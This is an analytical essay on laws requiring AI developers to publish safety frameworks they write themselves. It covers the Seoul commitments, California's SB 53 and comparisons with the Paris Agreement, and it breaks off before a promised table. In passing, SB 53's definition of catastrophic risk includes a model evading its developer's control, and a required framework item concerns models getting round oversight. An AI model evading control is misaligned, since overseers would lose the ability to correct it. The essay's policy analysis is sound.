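# Laws that require AI developers to publish safety frameworks they write themselves: do they constrain behaviour?

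## The hybrid design and what would count as evidence for it

A safety framework is a document in which the developer of a powerful AI model states which severe risks it tests for, what results will trigger action and what that action will be. Companies began publishing these documents voluntarily in September 2023, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, the research group that first proposed the idea. Governments later began to ask or require developers to have a framework, but they leave most of its content to the developers. That includes the threshold, the level of capability or risk at which a model needs stronger safeguards or the developer must pause or hold back a release.

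Three instruments follow this pattern, and their legal force differs. Sixteen companies accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. These commitments are voluntary, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of AI law and policy, still classes them that way. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is a binding statute. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice offers companies a way to meet their binding duties under the EU AI Act, which applies whether or not they sign the Code. A company that ignores its own framework therefore risks embarrassment under the Seoul commitments and legal penalties under SB 53.

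Whether this arrangement changes what developers do also matters for treaties. Some proposals for an international agreement on AI have a hybrid design, in which the procedures are binding but each party chooses its own commitments. States would have to publish a plan, report on it and explain any change, but each would decide what its plan promised. Company frameworks are the closest working trial of this design in AI, although companies answer to regulators and courts in a way that states mostly do not.

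### The Paris Agreement as the model

The design comes from climate law. Under Article 4 of the Paris Agreement, the climate treaty of 2015, each state must "prepare, communicate and maintain" a pledge, known as a nationally determined contribution. It must submit a new pledge every five years, with the information others need to understand it, and the treaty's secretariat records each pledge in a public registry. The state chooses what to pledge, so one government may promise an absolute cut in emissions across its whole economy and another may promise only to limit the growth of its emissions.

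A state must pursue domestic measures aimed at meeting its own target, but Bodansky (2021), in *Paris Agreement*, an introduction for the UN's online law library, stresses that it has no obligation to meet it. A state is in breach if it submits no pledge, but not if it submits one, tries in good faith and falls short.

Negotiators arrived at this design after two opposite failures. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding emission targets for developed countries through international bargaining and backed them with an enforcement body. The United States never ratified it, which Tech Policy Press' *After Paris* says all but scuttled the project, and few countries would accept a second round of targets. The Copenhagen Accord of 2009 was a political agreement without legal force. Countries wrote their own pledges, and some were so vague that nobody could tell what they promised. The Paris negotiators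 let countries choose the content of their pledges, as in Copenhagen, but used a treaty, as in Kyoto, and added detailed rules on accounting and reporting.

Those rules serve the purpose that binding targets served under Kyoto. States report every two years on their emissions and progress, and the reports are reviewed first by technical experts and then by other governments. Every five years the parties assess their collective progress, and under the treaty each new pledge is expected to go further than the last. States must also explain why they consider their pledges fair and ambitious. Rajamani and Bodansky (2019), in *The Paris Rulebook*, compare this to the requirement that judges give reasons, which lets others argue that the reasoning is faulty. They also cite a study of the first pledges that shows how weak the reasons can be. Many countries defended their pledges by pointing to their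 small share of world emissions, yet the countries with small shares together produced 24 per cent of the total.

The treaty's mixed record matters for AI. Nearly every state joined, but the first pledges were together too weak to meet the treaty's temperature goals, and the first stocktake, in 2023, found the parties still off track.

States also have less freedom to choose the content of their pledges than they once seemed to have. In a non-binding opinion in July 2025, the International Court of Justice advised that this content is "not entirely up to parties' discretion", as summarised in Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on the Obligations of States* (2025), and that each state must do its utmost to make its pledge as ambitious as it can. Rajamani (2026), in *The International Court of Justice on the Mitigation Obligations*, welcomes the result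 but finds parts of the reasoning strained. She also points to a gap that the Court could not close, which is that the treaty's compliance committee can pursue a state for failing to submit a pledge but not for submitting a poor one.

### Why anyone proposes it for AI

The main argument for copying the Paris Agreement is that more governments might sign. *Towards a Global AI Governance Framework Through Lessons From the Paris Agreement* (2026) assumes that a binding global treaty may be untenable because national interests and technological capacities differ too much. A government that would refuse a common ceiling on the size of its AI models might still agree to publish its own rules and report on them.

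Some support for this comes from Finke (2026), who favours common limits. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* assumes a treaty that caps the computing power anyone may use to train a model, and examines when and how states should relax the cap. Finke warns that a state becomes more likely to break an agreement that preserves too little of its sovereignty, and that where no state can physically halt another's AI development, the main reason to comply is the damage a violation would do to a state's reputation. But Finke ranks sovereignty second, after whether the agreement's conditions track the real level of risk, and a treaty whose members set their own thresholds offers no assurance that they do. Villalobos and Maas (2024), in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, take a middle position, favouring a convention of wide scope that sets specific common duties only on issues where states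 already converge.

The usual doubt about a duty to publish is that it will produce documents but little change in behaviour. Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement* says the freedom that the Paris Agreement gives states broadened participation, but also lets them pledge little and free-ride on others. A government that has missed its own target also has reason not to criticise others for missing theirs. The article adds that China and the United States may be less willing to restrain themselves in AI than in climate policy, since each regards AI as a source of strategic advantage. Even *Towards a Global AI Governance Framework Through Lessons From the Paris Agreement*, which favours the design, concedes that complete autonomy in setting goals does not produce results.

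One reply is to add checks. In *AI needs its own Paris Agreement* (2026), Ana Palacio, a former foreign minister of Spain, proposes combining evolving commitments with mandatory incident reporting, independent testing of dangerous systems and political bodies able to impose consequences. This is a reasonable answer to the doubt, but each common element, including the thresholds for enhanced scrutiny that Palacio also proposes, removes some of the freedom that was supposed to attract reluctant states. How much checking the design needs depends on how developers and states behave without checks.

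### What a safety framework contains

Most frameworks consist of if-then rules. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in the version that METR surveyed in December 2025, contains a fairly simple one.

The risk category is biological and chemical weapons. The test measures how much the model helps a person make one, often through an uplift trial, which compares how far novices get with and without the model. The threshold, which OpenAI labels "High", is the point at which the model gives someone with only basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. The safeguard is that OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches this level until its protections "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and that it must apply suitable security controls while developing the model. A higher threshold, "Critical", covers a model that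 could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new kind of threat. Such a model needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

Each step of the rule leaves room for judgement. OpenAI decides what help counts as "meaningful" and when a risk is small enough, and other developers use different thresholds. In the same survey, Anthropic's equivalent threshold is whether a model can significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to obtain and deploy a weapon. Google DeepMind's is whether the model adds to the expected harm at a severe scale. The same model could easily meet one of these thresholds and not another.

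The frameworks also differ in whether they set thresholds at all. METR counted twelve published frameworks in December 2025. All described measures to limit misuse of released models, nine set capability thresholds, and eight gave conditions for halting development. The framework of Cohere, a Canadian developer, had no capability thresholds and dealt with problems such as malware, insecure code and discriminatory outputs. SB 53 and the EU Code both require developers to address thresholds, but neither sets the level at which a model becomes too dangerous.

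### Four tests

A framework can succeed in one respect and fail in another, so it helps to ask four questions separately.

Whether a developer publishes a framework at all is the easiest thing to check. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) records that, after the February 2025 deadline that the Seoul companies had accepted, a civil-society tracker found that six firms had fully met the commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short. Publishing a framework is much less informative than failing to publish one, because a company can publish a framework that commits it to nothing.

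The next question is durability, or whether the framework's commitments stay in the text when they become hard to keep. A promise to withhold a dangerous model is easy to keep while no model is dangerous. A developer has most reason to rewrite it when a model nears the threshold, or when a competitor releases a similar one first. Anyone can check durability by comparing dated versions of the framework, provided the developer keeps the old ones available.

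Adherence means that the developer does what its current framework requires. This is harder for outsiders to judge because the company holds the evidence, such as test results, the date a safeguard went live and the minutes of a release decision. Loose wording makes it harder still. If a framework requires the developer to reduce a risk "sufficiently" and lets the developer decide what is sufficient, an accusation of breach soon becomes an argument about what "sufficiently" means.

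The last question, effect, is whether the framework changes a decision that the developer would otherwise have made. Only a positive answer to this question shows that the framework constrained anyone, and it is the hardest of the four to get. An observer can see that a company delayed a release or added a filter, but not what the same company would have done without a framework.

Good adherence to a framework does not by itself show that the framework constrains the developer. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, examined the parallel problem for treaties. They accepted as largely correct the finding that states mostly comply with international regulatory agreements, with little enforcement, but disputed the policy lessons other scholars had drawn from it. Compliance is easy when an agreement requires little more than its members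 would have done anyway. A developer that writes its own thresholds is well placed to make compliance easy in this way, since it knows its own plans and can set thresholds they already comply with.

Other pressures also push developers to do what their frameworks require. Suppose a developer finds that a new model can help a novice make a pathogen, and holds it back for two months to improve its filters. The framework required the delay, but the company's lawyers and the staff who manage its reputation with customers and governments probably wanted it too, the lawyers to avoid lawsuits. This makes the framework's effect hard to isolate, and the effect of legal force is no easier. Bodansky (2016), in *The Legal Character of the Paris Agreement*, wrote that one cannot say definitively how much the treaty's legally binding character matters.

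At the start of December 2026, SB 53 had been in force for only eleven months. Several of the developers it covers had published voluntary frameworks well before it took effect, so they were already doing part of what the law requires in the "before" period of any before-and-after comparison.

The best evidence that a framework constrained a company would be a record from the time showing that the company meant to release a model but held it back because of the framework. Weaker but useful evidence would be a burdensome step that one developer took under a specific clause and that rivals without such a clause did not take, or a change in a long-settled practice soon after a legal duty began.

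One could object that a first law should not be judged by its effect on companies' behaviour. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, describes the law's aim as generating evidence about AI risks for future policy. Companies design their own practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies check the claims. By that standard, SB 53 could succeed without changing any release, if the evidence leads to better rules later. The objection is fair for California but weaker for a treaty, because the better rules would need the consent of the same states that had refused common limits.

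### Classing revisions

A framework's durability depends on how one interprets changes to its text, and developers make such changes often. All twelve frameworks that METR surveyed provided for updates. Revisions fall into three classes, by their effect on the developer's obligations.

| Class | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Weakening | The developer removes a commitment, raises a threshold, narrows the scope, turns a duty into an aim or adds an exception | "We will not release the model without these safeguards" becomes "we aim to have these safeguards at release" |
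| Strengthening | The developer adds a commitment, lowers a threshold, widens the scope, turns an aim into a duty or drops an exception | Security controls that applied only from release now apply during training as well |
| Neutral | The wording, order or explanation changes and the obligations stay the same | The "High" level becomes "Level 3", with the same definition and the same safeguards |

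A new version of a framework often contains changes of more than one class, so the scheme applies to each clause separately, not to the document as a whole. A change's class also doesn't show whether the change was wise. A developer may have a good reason to weaken its framework, such as raising a threshold because the old one caught harmless models. The Paris Agreement is stricter about weakening, at least in its wording. It lets a state adjust its pledge at any time "with a view to enhancing its level of ambition", but has no matching provision for adjusting it downwards.

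Revisions are harder to classify when a developer replaces one kind of rule with another, for example a numerical test score with the judgement of an internal committee. Such a change is a weakening revision if the new text permits something the old text ruled out, even if the committee never uses the permission.

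## The 2024 Seoul commitments: the record before any law

The Seoul commitments called for much the same document as the later laws but had no legal force. Their record is therefore the closest we have to a baseline, since it shows what developers did when they risked little more than their reputations.

### What the companies promised

The British and South Korean governments announced the commitments on 21 May 2024. The first four of the eight paragraphs in the text, archived as AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), contain most of the substance. Each company promised to assess the risks of its most capable models before deploying them and, as appropriate, before and during training. Each also promised to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless mitigated, explain how it would keep risks within them, and state what it would do if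 a model reached one. If mitigations could not keep the risk below the threshold, the companies committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Michelle Donelan, then the UK's digital secretary, spoke of thresholds "beyond which they won't release" a model, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 27 nations and EU to set red lines*.

The companies also agreed to explain how they had chosen their thresholds, give specific examples of intolerable situations, and take input from trusted actors, including their home governments where appropriate. A closing definition states that "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached". A company may express a threshold as a capability, an estimate of risk or something else.

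The commitments also contain most of the procedural half of a hybrid design. Signatories promised to publish a framework before the next summit (France, early 2025), to report publicly on how they were carrying it out, and to explain publicly any change in their approach. They could withhold details that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. But the text names no body to review the frameworks and no consequence for a company that never publishes one.

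### Who published

The sixteen original signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu AI. 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and NVIDIA joined later. The UK government's official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), records new names on 7 February 2025, three days before the deadline.

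METR's first comparison of published frameworks, in August 2024, covered three. By March 2025, a month after the deadline, METR counted twelve, although its index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, listed xAI's as a draft. Ten came from the original sixteen signatories and two, Magic's and NVIDIA's, from the four that signed later. METR still counted twelve in December 2025.

Eight signatories are missing from that count. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025 version) says IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. The other six had published nothing that METR counted: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. The six include all three Chinese signatories, as *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also found.

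More recent evidence exists for two of the six. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which an AI safety nonprofit grades leading developers twice a year, found that neither Mistral nor Zhipu, now called Z.ai, had published a framework by 3 June 2026. Z.ai's chief executive had meanwhile signed an open letter calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely. In October 2026, Mistral launched Mistral Large 4, its most capable model to date, and advertised the model's performance on cybersecurity work. A week earlier, its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, had told CNBC that the American debate over AI safety was a cover for rivals' "negligence" and that Mistral would not slow down (Constantin, 2026, *'A cover for the negligence'*).

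### Whether the frameworks contain what Seoul asked for

The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, graded the original sixteen companies just after the deadline. It found that Meta and xAI, among others, had not kept the full promise, though both had published something by the deadline. The highest grade was a B-, for Anthropic.

The table compares METR's survey of the twelve frameworks with a second study, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), which scored the same twelve companies for SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI developers' risk management. The first three columns show whether METR found capability thresholds, conditions for halting deployment and conditions for halting development. The last gives SaferAI's overall score out of 100.

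| Company | Capability thresholds | Halting deployment | Halting development | SaferAI score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | 34 |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | 33 |
| G42 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 24 |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Yes | 21 |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | Yes | 20 |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes | 18 |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | No | 18 |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | No | 16 |
| NVIDIA | No | No | Yes | 16 |
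| Magic | Yes | No | Yes | 11 |
| Naver | No | Yes | No | 10 |
| Cohere | No | No | No | 8 |

Six frameworks contain all three elements, so fewer than a third of the twenty Seoul signatories wrote the core of the promise into a framework in any form. This test is slightly harsh, since the commitments allowed other kinds of thresholds. Cohere, for instance, rates harms by likelihood and severity.

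Where thresholds exist, outsiders often cannot tell whether a model has crossed them. Stelling and colleagues gave eight of the twelve companies scores of 10 per cent or less for quantitative thresholds. OpenAI came closer to a measurable rule in one area, AI that speeds up AI research. Its threshold is reached when a generational improvement, such as the step from its o1 model to o3, takes a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and that pace lasts for several months. No company set a measurable standard for its safeguards, such as a maximum success rate for attackers trying to get round them.

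The companies did worst at explaining their choices. Stelling and colleagues found no company that documented how it decided what level of risk to accept. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) reports that Anthropic acknowledged in writing that it was "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold" for weapons risks, and wrote that it kept a more specific list of worrying capabilities, which it shared only with selected organisations. Under the Seoul text, companies may withhold such dangerous details but should still explain how they arrived at their thresholds.

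Companies also weakened the promise to stop when they wrote their frameworks. No company scored above 50 per cent for its commitment to halt development when safeguards fall short. Meta's commitment applied only to a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, so it might not cover a model that added to a danger already available elsewhere. Under the 2025 version of its framework that SaferAI graded, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer reached a dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards. OpenAI's framework had a similar clause. The Seoul text has no exception for what competitors do, so a company could follow its own framework and still break its Seoul commitment.

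### How much the grades mean

SaferAI's scores were low, with a median of 18 per cent, but interpreting them requires knowing how they were calculated. Stelling and colleagues took 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power and grouped them under four equally weighted headings: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. They scored each company from 0 to 100 per cent on each criterion, marking down phrases such as "we may consider". Two researchers did the initial scoring and two others reviewed it.

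No AI company has had decades to develop such practices, so comparing 34 per cent with 100 per cent is not very informative. A better comparison is with 54 per cent, the score a company would get by copying the best existing provision on every criterion. Developers had already published each of those provisions, so it is hard to argue that they were all impractical. The gap was widest for governance, which includes risk committees and audits, and companies could have borrowed existing practices from banks or nuclear operators.

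The scores have weaknesses. SaferAI helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati developer, which it then ranked third. It graded only the documents, so a careless company with a thorough framework outscores a cautious one with a thin framework. Graders also disagree. SaferAI scored Meta slightly above Google DeepMind, while AI Lab Watch, which looks at a wider range of conduct, gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5 per cent.

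The Future of Life Institute grades companies by a different method. A panel of experts, seven of them in 2026, reads the public evidence and companies' survey answers and assigns letter grades, which the institute averages. The table shows its grades for safety frameworks alone, from the *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025), the *AI Safety Index Report* (December 2025) and the 2026 edition.

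| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C+ | C |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | C- |
| xAI | D+ | D+ | D |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | F | D- | D- |
| Mistral | Not graded | Not graded | F |
| Alibaba (did not sign) | Not graded | F | D- |
| DeepSeek (did not sign) | F | F | F |

The July 2025 grades best show what the voluntary system produced, because the EU's duties for general-purpose models began that August and SB 53 took effect the following January. No company earned more than a C that July. Later grades mix the effects of new laws, new frameworks and changed evidence, and the lowest ones are hard to interpret. Z.ai signed the commitments and Alibaba did not, but neither has published a framework and both hold the same grade in 2026, so signing without publishing made no difference that the panel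 could see. The Future of Life Institute attributes both companies' ratings largely to China's regulatory environment.

### Lapses after publication

Among companies that did publish a safety framework, xAI has the clearest documented lapse. In July 2025 it released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers normally report safety tests, although it had promised in its framework to share evaluation results. The Seoul signatories had also committed to publicly reporting their models' capabilities and limitations.

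xAI's draft framework of February 2025 set specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded those for cyber capabilities. According to Stelling and colleagues, xAI dropped the capability thresholds from the final version, which it published in August, a month after releasing Grok 4. METR still lists xAI among the nine developers with thresholds because the final framework uses quantitative benchmarks. A count of thresholds therefore depends heavily on what the counter accepts as one.

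Signatories had promised to explain changes of approach publicly, but some did not. Stelling and colleagues found that both xAI and Google DeepMind had weakened parts of their frameworks during 2025 without clear justification. In 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally and explained why at length. The explanation met the Seoul promise to give reasons, but dropping the commitment is hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise not to develop a model whose risks cannot be kept below the threshold.

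There have probably been more lapses than the known ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the evidence, notes that outside checks on whether companies follow their frameworks remain limited, partly because little information is public and no standard audit exists.

### Did Seoul change what companies did?

The Seoul commitments may have spread the practice of writing frameworks even though they carried no penalties, and the timing supports this reading. Nine frameworks appeared between METR's first survey and March 2025, several months before the EU's duties began and nearly a year before SB 53 took effect. Some of the nine may have appeared without the commitments, since companies could see regulation coming. But if fear of regulation had been the main cause, we would expect more frameworks to appear as the laws drew closer, and METR's count did not change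 for the rest of 2025.

Seoul may instead have mostly recorded what leading firms already did. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy, describes the commitments as drawing on frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already adopted. Seoul therefore required little new from those three. They also wrote better frameworks than most of the companies that followed. Their SaferAI scores are 34, 33 and 20 per cent, while the median for the nine newcomers is 16 per cent. The three frameworks in which METR found no capability thresholds all came from newcomers.

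Companies' earlier pledges to the White House show a similar pattern. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored sixteen companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators drawn from those pledges, using what the companies had disclosed by the end of 2024. The average score was 54 per cent. The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety body, which suggests that the firms that keep their pledges are mainly those already inclined to do so. Wang and colleagues could not tell whether the pledges had changed any company's conduct, because nobody had set up a way to monitor that.

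Both readings of Seoul are partly right, because they concern different companies. The commitments probably led firms such as Amazon, Naver and NVIDIA to write frameworks they would otherwise have written later or not at all. They had the least visible effect on the companies whose models come closest to the thresholds, which already had frameworks. Some newcomers went further than the leaders. G42 was the only company with a proper management-level risk committee, and NVIDIA promised regular safety drills. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies further from the frontier can promise more because they face less pressure to carry out what they write.

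Later summits did not add enforcement. The Paris summit in February 2025 was the deadline, but the only revision recorded on the UK government's page is the addition of more names just before the summit. In July 2026, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reported that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement.

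## California's SB 53: what the law requires and what it leaves to the developer

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires each developer to publish a framework, explain any changes to it and follow it. The companies that signed the Seoul commitments had already promised to do the first two. They had also promised to hold back a model whose risks they could not keep below their threshold, which SB 53 does not require. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

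### Which companies and risks the law covers

SB 53 applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. The heaviest duties, including the safety framework, fall only on a "large frontier developer", which is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. When Newsom signed the bill, San Francisco Public Press counted five companies that the law would cover: Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI.

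Smaller developers above the computing threshold must publish basic facts about each new model and report serious incidents. But the enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), lists only large frontier developers in its clause on fines, so the Act sets no fine for a smaller company that ignores these duties.

A framework has to cover only catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. A model that helped criminals commit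 ten thousand small frauds would not meet the definition, however large the total loss.

### What a framework must describe

A large frontier developer must describe how it approaches ten matters:

1. building national standards, international standards and industry best practice into the framework
2. defining and assessing the thresholds it uses to identify a model that could pose a catastrophic risk
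3. applying mitigations in response to those assessments
4. reviewing the assessments and mitigations when it decides whether to release a model or use it extensively in-house
5. using third parties to assess risks and mitigations
6. updating the framework
7. protecting the weights of unreleased models (the numbers that determine what a model does) from theft or tampering
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
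9. governing itself so that all this happens
10. managing catastrophic risk from in-house use, including the risk that a model gets round oversight.

The second item refers to thresholds "used by the large frontier developer", and no other clause sets their level or requires a developer to pause when a model crosses one, so the law leaves both decisions to the developer. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis written for legislators just before the final votes, describes the bill as prescribing no particular standards and requiring developers only to explain "whether and how" they assess, mitigate and manage catastrophic risks. On that reading, a developer could satisfy the fifth item by writing that it uses no outside testers.

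Some frameworks would still not meet the requirements on this list. Cohere's framework contains no capability thresholds, so it would probably not satisfy the second item if Cohere were large enough for the law to apply.

### Publishing, following and changing the framework

SB 53's central sentence requires a large frontier developer to write a framework, put it into practice, "comply with" it and post it prominently on its website. The words "comply with" create an adherence duty, a legal duty for developers to follow the frameworks they publish. This closes a gap that *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) had pointed out a few months earlier. The report said that a company that released a model without following its own safety policy might create a clear risk yet break no existing law.

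The developer must review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". The clause on fines does not list failure to do this review. That omission may matter little, because a developer that promises a yearly review in its framework and then skips it would break its duty to follow the framework.

A developer that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. It needs nobody's approval, and SB 53 sets no standard for the justification. The law also treats revisions that weaken the framework the same as those that strengthen it, whereas the Paris Agreement at least provides for countries to adjust their climate pledges towards greater ambition.

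A large frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the day it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report summarises the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps the developer took to fulfil its framework. Most leading companies already published something similar in their system cards, and the law accepts a system card that contains the required information. For models it uses in-house, the developer sends summaries of its risk assessments to the California Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, but the public does not see these summaries.

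SB 53 also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Large developers also must not make such statements about whether they follow their frameworks. The law exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances, so a sincere but careless statement can still violate it. The exemption covers only statements, so a developer that sincerely but wrongly believes it has followed its framework has still failed to comply with it.

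The other large exception lets a developer redact whatever it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe what it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. But the Act gives no official a right to see that text, so the attorney general would have to obtain it through ordinary investigative powers or a lawsuit.

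### Penalties and whistleblowers

A large frontier developer can be fined for failing to publish or send a required document, making a forbidden statement, failing to report an incident, or failing to comply with its own framework. The fine depends on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million for each one. Only the attorney general can sue to collect it. Watchdog groups and other critics, such as those who accuse OpenAI of breaking its framework, can complain to the attorney general but cannot sue for the penalty themselves.

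SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million per violation applies only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it is always less than 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. The share is far lower for the leading developers. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter alone, which makes the maximum fine less than 0.01 per cent of that quarter's revenue. The law does not define what counts as a single violation, so a court that counted each model or each broken promise separately could reach a larger total.

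SB 53 fines developers for failing to disclose required information, making false statements or not following their own frameworks, not for the harm a catastrophe causes. San Francisco Public Press therefore misdescribes the fine when it calculates that the $1 million cap comes to $20,000 per life in a catastrophe that kills 50 people. A developer that followed its framework, reported everything honestly and still contributed to a catastrophe would owe nothing under SB 53, although victims could sue under other laws, which the Act leaves in place. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations told the Assembly committee that $1 million was excessive for what might be a paperwork error, and asked for at least 60 days to correct mistakes. For a company of Anthropic's size, the publicity of a lawsuit and the documents it might reveal would probably do more harm than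 the fine.

Because the company holds most of the evidence of a breach, enforcement is likely to depend on employees. SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with the power to act. They need reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated the Act. If such an employee sues over retaliation and shows that the report contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

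Under the enacted text, these protections do not depend on anyone having been hurt, contrary to a later San Francisco Public Press article, which reported that they mostly begin only then. The definition of a critical safety incident helps determine which employees are protected, but it does not limit what they may report. A safety researcher who reveals that a company skipped a promised test is reporting a violation of the Act, even if no one has been harmed.

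The article makes a stronger case that the final amendments removed protection for contractors, including the outside testers developers often rely on. Employees in other jobs still have California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal conduct. SB 53 helps them indirectly by making it illegal for a developer to break its own framework.

### A worked example

Suppose that a developer with $2 billion in annual revenue publishes a framework in January. Its threshold for biological weapons is lenient, since only a model that guides a novice through every step of making a known pathogen crosses it. The developer promises to release a model above the threshold only with a filter that blocks dangerous biology questions. This is lawful because SB 53 requires the developer to describe a threshold, and even a lenient one qualifies.

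In May, tests show that a new model crosses the threshold. The developer raises the threshold, so that a model now crosses it only if it can help a novice make an entirely new pathogen. Within 30 days the developer publishes the new text, explaining that competitors' models already give the same help as its own. It then releases the model without the filter. **This is lawful too**, although the revision weakens the framework and the January text would have kept the model off the market until the filter was ready. The law requires the developer to give a reason, but not a good one. The developer would break the law if the reason were materially false, for instance if it knew that no competitor's model gave such help.

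In October, a stronger model crosses the raised threshold. The filter still isn't ready, but the developer releases the model anyway. This violates the law because the developer has not complied with its own framework. The attorney general would have to prove only that the framework required a filter and the model had none, not that the model hurt anyone or was dangerous. If the transparency report said the filter was working, that would be a second violation, unless the developer honestly and reasonably believed it was.

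The developer could have avoided the October breach by first deleting its promise of a filter. SB 53 does not prevent a company from releasing a dangerous model without safeguards, but it requires the company to withdraw its promise publicly and explain why. This requirement may deter a company that cares what customers, staff and legislators think.

Even this protection has a weakness, because the 30 days for publishing a change appear to run from the change itself. A developer might amend its framework on Monday, release the model on Tuesday and publish the amendment the following month. The attorney general could argue that the developer must comply with its published framework, which on Tuesday would still be the old one, but the statute does not make clear whether that argument is correct.

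### How SB 1047 became SB 53

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, had earlier proposed a stricter law. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), developers would also have written their own safety protocols, but the bill limited what they could write. The protocol had to set out protections that, if they worked, would satisfy a duty to take reasonable care against critical harms such as mass casualties. It had to state its requirements objectively enough for a third party to "readily ascertain" whether the developer had met them, and a phrase like "sufficiently minimize" would probably not meet that standard. The bill also prohibited the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. In the example above, raising the threshold in May would not have made the release lawful if the risk was unreasonable.

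Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier AI safety bill, in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" while smaller, specialised models became just as dangerous (Newsom, 2024). He also wanted any law to be based on an empirical analysis of how AI systems were developing.

SB 53 does little to meet the first objection. It uses the same computing threshold as SB 1047 and adds a revenue test. The trade associations opposed it partly for that reason, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek as a small developer with powerful models. Newsom signed it anyway, which suggests that how much SB 1047 demanded of developers had mattered more to him than which developers it covered. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts Broad AI Safety Measure Mandating Standardized Disclosure and Transparency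 Practices* (2025) describes SB 53 as Wiener's attempt to step back from direct mandates and pursue similar goals through transparency and reporting.

After the veto, Newsom commissioned a report from a working group of academics and policy experts. In the report, Bommasani and colleagues took no position on any particular bill. Their motto was "trust but verify", and they stressed that transparency is "often insufficient" without separate means of verification. Wiener then revised SB 53 to bring it closer to the report, according to *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53* (Lima-Strong, 2025).

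Late amendments in August and September 2025 removed many of the bill's verification requirements. The table tracks five provisions from SB 1047 to the final law, using the Assembly committee's list of changes.

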